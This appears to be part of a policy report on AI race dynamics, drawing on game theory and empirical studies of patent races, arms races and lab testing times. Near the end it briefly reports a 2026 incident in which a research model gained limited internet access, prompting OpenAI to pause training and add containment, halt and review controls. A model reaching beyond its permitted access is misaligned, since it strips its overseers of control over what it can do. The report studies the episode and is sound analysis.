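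Scharre also warns that states could rush unsafe systems into use without any surge in spending. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. According to an article in Lawfare, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that the risks of moving too slowly with military AI outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

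The label can still affect policy if it makes leaders believe a rival is further ahead than it is. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) reports that American experts urged a rapid missile build-up because they thought the Soviet Union was ahead. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, against about forty American ones.

### Why a country might attack before it loses

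A country that expects to lose for good may attack while it still can, even if both sides would prefer a peaceful bargain. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100. If they fight today, each has an even chance of taking all of it. Each side also loses 10 by fighting, win or lose, so each expects 40. A peaceful division that gave A 55 and B 45 would be better for both.

But if A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it will soon be able to take everything. A can promise B 45 now, but later it will gain 45 by breaking the promise, and B will have no way to punish it. B foresees this and attacks. James Fearon described this kind of commitment problem in 1995 as one of the main reasons rational states might fight. Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which is on Zwetsloot's reading list. The problem is most severe when a large, rapid shift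 in power is coming, and a win that would end the competition for good is an extreme case.

The leader may also be tempted to strike before power shifts, though this does not make war inevitable. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers a country that has nuclear weapons and expects its rival to get them next year. The country can attack now or give up its advantage. The United States faced this choice with the Soviet Union in the 1940s and did not attack. In the early 1960s it considered stopping China's nuclear programme, but again held back.

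### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this reasoning to argue against an American race to superintelligence. Advocates of the race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that China would then have reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres or chip factories it depends on.

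Whether B should attack A's project depends on how likely the project is to succeed and how likely an attack is to start an all-out war. Suppose B has 50 now and will lose all of it if the project succeeds. A limited strike would certainly stop the project. It would leave B with 40, or with nothing if it started an all-out war. If the chance of such a war is 10 per cent, B expects 36 from striking, so striking is better than waiting if the project is more than 28 per cent likely to succeed. If the chance of all-out war is 50 per cent, that threshold rises to 60 per cent.

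Katzke and Futerman identify three conditions under which the United States could avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have less reason to race them. The United States might keep its project secret, but the data centres, energy use and researchers would be hard to hide. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning, but this would require a close race, without the large lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work. Spying creates a dilemma, because successful Chinese spying would keep China close behind, while good American security might persuade China to attack.

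They describe two other dangers of the race. The rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control the AI. And even if the AI could be controlled, the few people in charge of it might gain a decisive advantage over their own country's citizens, which would undermine the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman therefore model the race as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their table lists the two states' payoffs in reverse of the usual order.) By the same calculation as in Jervis's stag hunt, a state needs to be only 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back in order to do the same. This is why they think imperfect inspections could be enough.

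The result depends on the assumption that a state gains little by racing alone. If that payoff were 8 instead of 2, the required confidence would be 33 per cent, and if it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Advocates of racing who expect to control superintelligence would set the payoff high. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which fear alone would justify racing. If American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own AI, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not, they may prefer to go first.

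The case for a treaty also depends on being able to recognize a superintelligence project. Limits on AI in general face the inspection problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to identify, as long as it needs the largest data centres. They acknowledge that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, could remove this advantage.

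### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could use the danger of attack to keep the peace, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Hatz summarizes it, each power's AI infrastructure would be vulnerable to attack by the others, which could deter any of them from trying to dominate through superintelligence. If this worked, a final victory would no longer let the leader escape punishment, because rivals would act before it had won.

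The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, but it would have to decide whether to sabotage an AI project by estimating the project's chance of success. In the example above, B has reason to strike only if it thinks that chance is more than 28 per cent. A could keep advancing while B's estimate stayed below that figure, and B might discover too late that its estimate was wrong. B might also overestimate A's progress and attack a project that posed no such threat.

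Hatz also reports that Seth Baum and colleagues suggested rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This would weaken deterrence by sabotage, because the threat would protect an attempt at domination as well as ordinary data centres. If A's threat of retaliation raised the chance of all-out war from 10 to 50 per cent, B would strike only if it thought A's project was more than 60 per cent likely to succeed.

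Data centres that train advanced AI may also serve hospitals, banks and other civilian customers. An attack on them could do wide damage, which might make a government reluctant to carry out a threat of sabotage and its rival more likely to retaliate if it did. Sabotage may also only delay a project, so the saboteur would have to be able to strike again.

Mutual vulnerability could still give rivals a reason to negotiate. Hatz cites an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. By the same reasoning, China is unlikely to accept an AI treaty that locks in an American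 lead, even if it fears superintelligence.

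## How well the theories describe real races

Deterrence by sabotage works only if governments judge a rival's progress and respond to it roughly as the models assume. Researchers have tested some of race theory's assumptions by studying drug companies, disk-drive makers, biologists, laboratory volunteers and great powers, but they have much less evidence about AI developers. The theories are generally right about why competitors hurry, but worse at predicting how much effort they make and how they respond to one another's moves.

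### Do drug companies react to their rivals?

Economics textbooks often explain patent races with the example of two drug companies pursuing the same patent. Cockburn and Henderson's *Racing to Invest?* (1994) tested this account against 20 years of confidential records of spending and results from ten companies. Five were American and five European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research.

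Cockburn describes the study in a chapter of *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Sussex and Marchant, 1999) and compares a simple patent race to the Klondike gold rush. When news of gold spreads, everyone sets off at once, and every nugget one digger finds leaves fewer for the rest. If drug research works like this, companies should increase their spending together, and one company's success should make its rivals less successful.

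Cockburn and Henderson measured spending on narrow research programmes, such as a single class of blood-pressure drugs. To identify discoveries that might start a race, they looked at the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year. They measured success by counting important patents, meaning those a company had filed in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan.

Neither prediction fit the data well. The best predictor of a company's spending on a programme was its spending the year before. After allowing for events that affected every company, Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between rivals' investments, and Cockburn reported none in a later chapter. Companies also tended to be more successful, not less, when their rivals succeeded. A company whose competitors were 10 per cent more productive than average was itself about 2 per cent more productive, probably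 because it learned from their discoveries.

The missing correlation is evidence against models in which each firm automatically matches its rival, as states do in Richardson's model, but it is much weaker evidence against contest theory. In a Tullock contest between two equal firms for a prize of 100, each spends 25. If one raised its spending to 30, the other's best reply would be 24.8, barely less than before. When a rival spends more, there is more of the prize to win back, but each unit of spending wins back less of it. These effects nearly cancel when the firms start out equal. Two firms can therefore waste half the prize on their rivalry without their spending moving together.

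A follower that has already given up would not respond to the leader's spending either. Cockburn acknowledges that this could explain the weak correlation, and the 1983 model by Fudenberg and colleagues predicts such behaviour when a race can support only one firm.

The link between rivals' successes is harder to reconcile with a race for a single prize. Cockburn's explanation is that drug research has many prizes, because patients respond differently to similar drugs and a company that comes second may still have a useful product to sell. The study covers only drug discovery, and companies may compete differently when they develop and test drugs. Cockburn and Henderson also had no measure of the research's value to society, so they could not determine whether the industry did too much of it.

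### Who innovates in disk drives?

Economists disagree about whether the leader or the follower works harder. In Harris and Vickers's model of a race with uncertain progress, the leader works harder. In Reinganum's model, an established firm has less reason to hurry than a newcomer, because its new product would replace profits it already earns.

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Lerner tested whether leaders or followers innovate more in the disk-drive industry. The industry suits the test because a firm whose drives store more data in the same space can take customers from its competitors. Lerner found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's theory predicts. The pattern remained after he allowed for technological opportunities, shortages of finance and firms entering or leaving the industry. It was weaker among firms that made drives for their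 own use and in periods with many entrants, when a firm may have less reason to watch any one rival.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) examines the motive behind such delays, using data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had lower costs than entrants and strong reasons to innovate before a rival did, but they still innovated later. Igami estimates that the wish to protect sales of existing products explains at least 51 per cent of the difference in timing. This supports Reinganum's explanation but does not directly confirm Lerner's result, because an established firm is not always the technological leader.

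Other data on the industry also show leapfrogging. The leader in one year was less likely to advance in the next than the firms just behind it. Firms that had fallen far behind survived longer than would be expected in a winner-take-all race. The discouragement effect therefore seems to have been weak in this industry, where a follower could overtake the leader and each new generation of drives offered another prize.

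*Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether the payoffs to innovation in AI might produce a similar pattern. The answer depends partly on how much a leading laboratory earns from models that its next one would replace. If it earns a lot, it has a reason to wait that a newcomer lacks. That reason disappears if the leader expects a rival to make its current models obsolete anyway.

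### Biologists who hurry to publish

The best evidence that competition makes people less careful comes from structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They deposit these structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect.

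*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) starts from a model in which a scientist chooses how long to work on a project. More time improves the result but raises the risk that somebody else will publish first. Important projects attract more competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important projects most.

To test this, Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein in advance to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The higher-ranked projects were 60 per cent more likely to be part of a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

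Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which receive public money to study a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20 per cent of their structures appear in journals, against more than 80 per cent of other scientists'. These groups spent more time on important proteins, not less. The quality of their work still fell as importance rose, but much less steeply than other scientists' did. Hill and Stein subtracted these groups' pattern from that of other scientists to estimate that competition shortened work on the most important proteins by over four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

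They also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive an imaginary project seemed. Researchers who thought the project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This suggests that the problem extends beyond proteins, although people may behave differently in a real project.

These findings support the central assumption of the 2013 AI race model, that competitors take less care in order to move faster. They also suggest a danger that the model leaves out because it assumes a fixed number of teams. If AGI looks more valuable, more developers may join the race, and each may then become less careful.

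Haste has very different consequences in structural biology and AI. In structural biology, later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment for about 120,000 dollars. Hill and Stein put the total cost of such repairs since 1971 at between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars. After an AI disaster that affects everyone, nobody may be able to repeat the work more carefully. AI developers therefore have a stronger reason for caution than biologists, so the effect of racing on quality in biology is a poor estimate of its effect in AI.

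### What second place is worth

In the simplest patent-race model, the loser gets nothing. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured what losers get in structural biology. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams independently finished the same structure before any of them published it.

Losing teams published almost as often as winners, but their papers received 21 per cent fewer citations. In a race between two teams, the loser therefore got about 44 per cent of their combined citations. Five years later, scientists on losing teams were also about 6 per cent less likely to be depositing new structures.

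Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen if a rival published first.

| | Scientists' average estimate | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that a rival publishes first while a paper is under review** | 27% | 3% |
| **Chance of still publishing after losing** | 67% | 85% |
| **Citations lost compared with the winner** | 59% | 21% |

Contest theory predicts that such mistakes will make people work harder, because effort depends on the difference between winning and losing. Suppose two teams divide credit worth 100 and the race is a Tullock contest with a decisiveness of 1. With the actual division, about 56 to 44, each team would spend about 3. With the division that scientists expect, about 71 to 29, each would spend about 10.5, more than three times as much.

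Accurate information about what coming second would mean could therefore slow some races without any agreement between the competitors. It would speed up a race if the competitors had underestimated how bad losing would be. In an ordinary AI market, a laboratory that releases a model a month late can still sell it, and past sales give some idea of how much the delay costs. Competitors racing for a decisive strategic advantage have no such record from which to estimate the consequences of losing.

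The 21 per cent figure may also be too low for scientists who lose earlier in a project. The main data include only teams that had finished their work, and some teams that lost earlier probably abandoned their projects. Scientists who carried on after an early loss took 1.4 years longer to finish than those who lost at the last stage, often because they broadened the project to make it different from the winner's.

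### Contests in the laboratory

Experiments avoid many of these difficulties because the experimenter sets the prize and observes every player's effort. Volunteers typically receive some money, choose how much to spend to improve their chance of winning a prize, and keep the rest.

Participants in contest experiments depart from theory most consistently by spending too much. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that in 30 experiments with Tullock's raffle, average effort was 72 per cent above the Nash equilibrium. The next table applies that figure to a prize of 100.

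| Players | Each spends in equilibrium | Each spends if effort is 72% higher | Each player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 43 | 7 instead of 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 27.5 | −7.5 instead of 4 |

With five players, the group would spend about 138 to win a prize of 100. Volunteers have lost money on average in some experiments. They overspend less, or not at all, in tournaments of the type Lazear and Rosen studied and in all-pay auctions with only two bidders.

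Sheremeta discusses several reasons why people overspend in contests. Some enjoy winning for its own sake, and those who spend money in a contest with no prize also spend more when there is one. Others make mistakes, act on impulse or care about doing better than their opponent. Overspending is even greater in contests between groups, perhaps because people feel loyal to their own side and hostile to the other, so companies and governments may not be more restrained than individuals. But companies and governments can hire analysts and take months over a decision, while the volunteers in these experiments play for small sums and decide in minutes.

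Contest theory is much better at predicting what makes effort rise or fall. In most experiments, volunteers spend more when the prize is larger and less when luck matters more. Adding players raises total spending, although each player may spend less. Weaker players also spend less against stronger ones, so the discouragement effect has clearer support in these simple contests than in the disk-drive industry.

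The evidence from races with several rounds is more mixed. Sheremeta cites experiments in which effort falls as one player gets further ahead, which fits the prediction that effort peaks when rivals are level. Kassab and Xie's experiment also supports that prediction, but the earlier test of Harris and Vickers's model supports it less strongly.

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested the related idea that tougher competition affects level rivals and laggards in opposite ways. They paired volunteers as rival firms. A player one step ahead earned 200 points per round, and the one behind earned nothing. Level players earned 100 each if competition was absent and nothing if it was intense. Players could pay to improve their chance of moving up a step.

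Under intense competition, a level player who moves ahead gains 200 points in the next payment instead of 100, while a laggard who catches up gains no immediate reward. As predicted, level players invested 28 to 35 per cent more under intense competition, and laggards invested less. Laggards' investment fell more when the game was likely to end soon. A laggard who expects a long game still has a reason to catch up, because they could take the lead later.

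This experiment varied how tough the competition was, so it does not directly test whether evenly matched players try harder than unequal ones. For AI policy, it suggests that the same measure could speed up some laboratories and slow others. A price war might push two leading laboratories to do more research while causing a distant third to give up, at least if the third saw little chance of leading.

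### Do arms races lead to war?

Michael Wallace, the political scientist whose definition of an arms race Scharre uses, also studied whether races make war more likely. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), he examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and classified each by how fast the two states' military spending had been growing beforehand.

| | Disputes that became wars | Disputes that did not | Share that became wars |
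|---|---|---|---|
| **After an arms race** | 23 | 5 | 82% |
| **Without an arms race** | 3 | 68 | 4% |

Critics soon questioned how Wallace had counted his cases. He treated each pair of states in a larger war as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied many of his 26 wars, even though these pairs went to war for closely connected reasons. He also multiplied the two states' growth rates to identify a race, so one state's very rapid build-up could qualify as a race even if the other had barely reacted.

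Paul Diehl (1983) combined the connected cases and counted only build-ups by both sides. With these changes, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars were not preceded by one. The strength of Wallace's result thus depended heavily on how he coded the cases.

Both men studied only states that were already in a dispute. If arms races prevent some disputes, this sample leaves out those cases. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) instead looked for races between pairs of rival states, whether or not a dispute followed. They counted a race when both states increased military spending or personnel by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. Rivals in a race were more likely to have a dispute and to go to war, which is evidence against the view that races usually deter conflict.

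It still does not show that the races caused the wars, because states arm when they expect to fight. Glaser asks whether a different policy would have protected a state better. Answering that requires evidence about what its leaders knew and what else they could have done, which a count of wars does not provide.

Evidence on military AI is even thinner. Kempkey and colleagues use historical cases and a review of other research to forecast that smaller wars will speed up competition in military AI. They note that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge, but caution that their probabilities concern the direction of a change, not its size.

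### Racing against a rival who is behind

In the security dilemma, a state may race because it wrongly believes its rival is racing. American and British scientists began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one. The German army had concluded by 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and in late 1944 Allied investigators found papers showing how little progress Germany had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

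Something similar happened with the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union. The American government went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after the 1961 estimate showed that the United States was well ahead. In both cases the programme outlasted the fear that had helped to start it, because by then it had other purposes and supporters. Correcting a false belief may therefore be more likely to prevent a race than to stop one already under way.

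These cases are famous because the rival turned out to be weak, so they do not show how often governments overestimate each other. American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several years earlier than most analysts expected.

### What outsiders can observe about AI laboratories

Race theory predicts that AI laboratories will take less care when a rival is close. Testing this prediction requires data on how far apart the laboratories are in the race and how long they test their models.

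Public rankings give a rough measure of the gaps. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models without knowing which is which. The gap between the two highest-ranked models fell from 4.9 per cent in 2023 to 0.7 per cent in 2024. But the ranking covers only released models, and a laboratory may be further ahead or behind with the systems it uses internally.

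There is some evidence that testing time has fallen. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Tests became shorter and gaps narrowed over the same period, as race theory predicts, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other. Hill and Stein could separate the effects of haste from those of difficulty because some biologists worked on similar proteins under less pressure to be first. AI has few comparable groups, since most developers with enough computing power to train a leading model also compete to sell one.

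Researchers could instead compare a laboratory's planned testing times with its actual ones. If a laboratory planned eight weeks of tests for a model but finished in five after a rival's surprise release, competition would be a likely cause, provided that tests of models unaffected by the release kept to schedule. Laboratories would have to record their planned testing times before they knew what their rivals would do. They would also have to publish the number and difficulty of the tests, because an automated test that takes a day may be more thorough than a manual one that takes a week.

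### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI, a leading laboratory, twice paused some of its work without a common agreement among laboratories to do so. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

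In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described the changes that followed. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can halt a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

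The pauses are good evidence against the strongest claim about AI competition, that no leading company can risk stopping even briefly while its rivals continue. They do not show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both games a company may stop to fix a fault in its own systems if continuing would hurt it more than stopping. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could make such repairs and still refuse to slow down to reduce a danger that all companies share.

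The September pause also caused only a small loss of expected payoff, according to some models. By Gan's figures, a laboratory that stopped for 11 days while its rivals continued would lose about 1 per cent. Even a company under strong competitive pressure might accept that loss to avoid a serious accident. The new reviews may be better evidence than the pause of how much speed OpenAI will give up, because they can delay every later model.

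How rivals responded would be more informative. If they slowed down after learning of a pause, that would suggest that a visible stop can encourage restraint. If they sped up to take advantage of it, the case for enforcement would be stronger. A rival that did neither might have thought the pause was for repairs or learned of it too late to respond. Whatever the response, a temporary stop is a weak test of *Racing to Ruin*, in which stopping is permanent.

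A pause may also set a company back further as AI approaches superintelligence. If capability doubles every 18 months, a company that stops for 11 days falls about 1.4 per cent behind a rival that was level with it. In Bostrom's example, the same delay would leave the rival 37 per cent ahead 17 months after the crossover. A company that paused in September 2026 might therefore refuse to pause again near the end of a race, even if its leaders were just as worried about safety.
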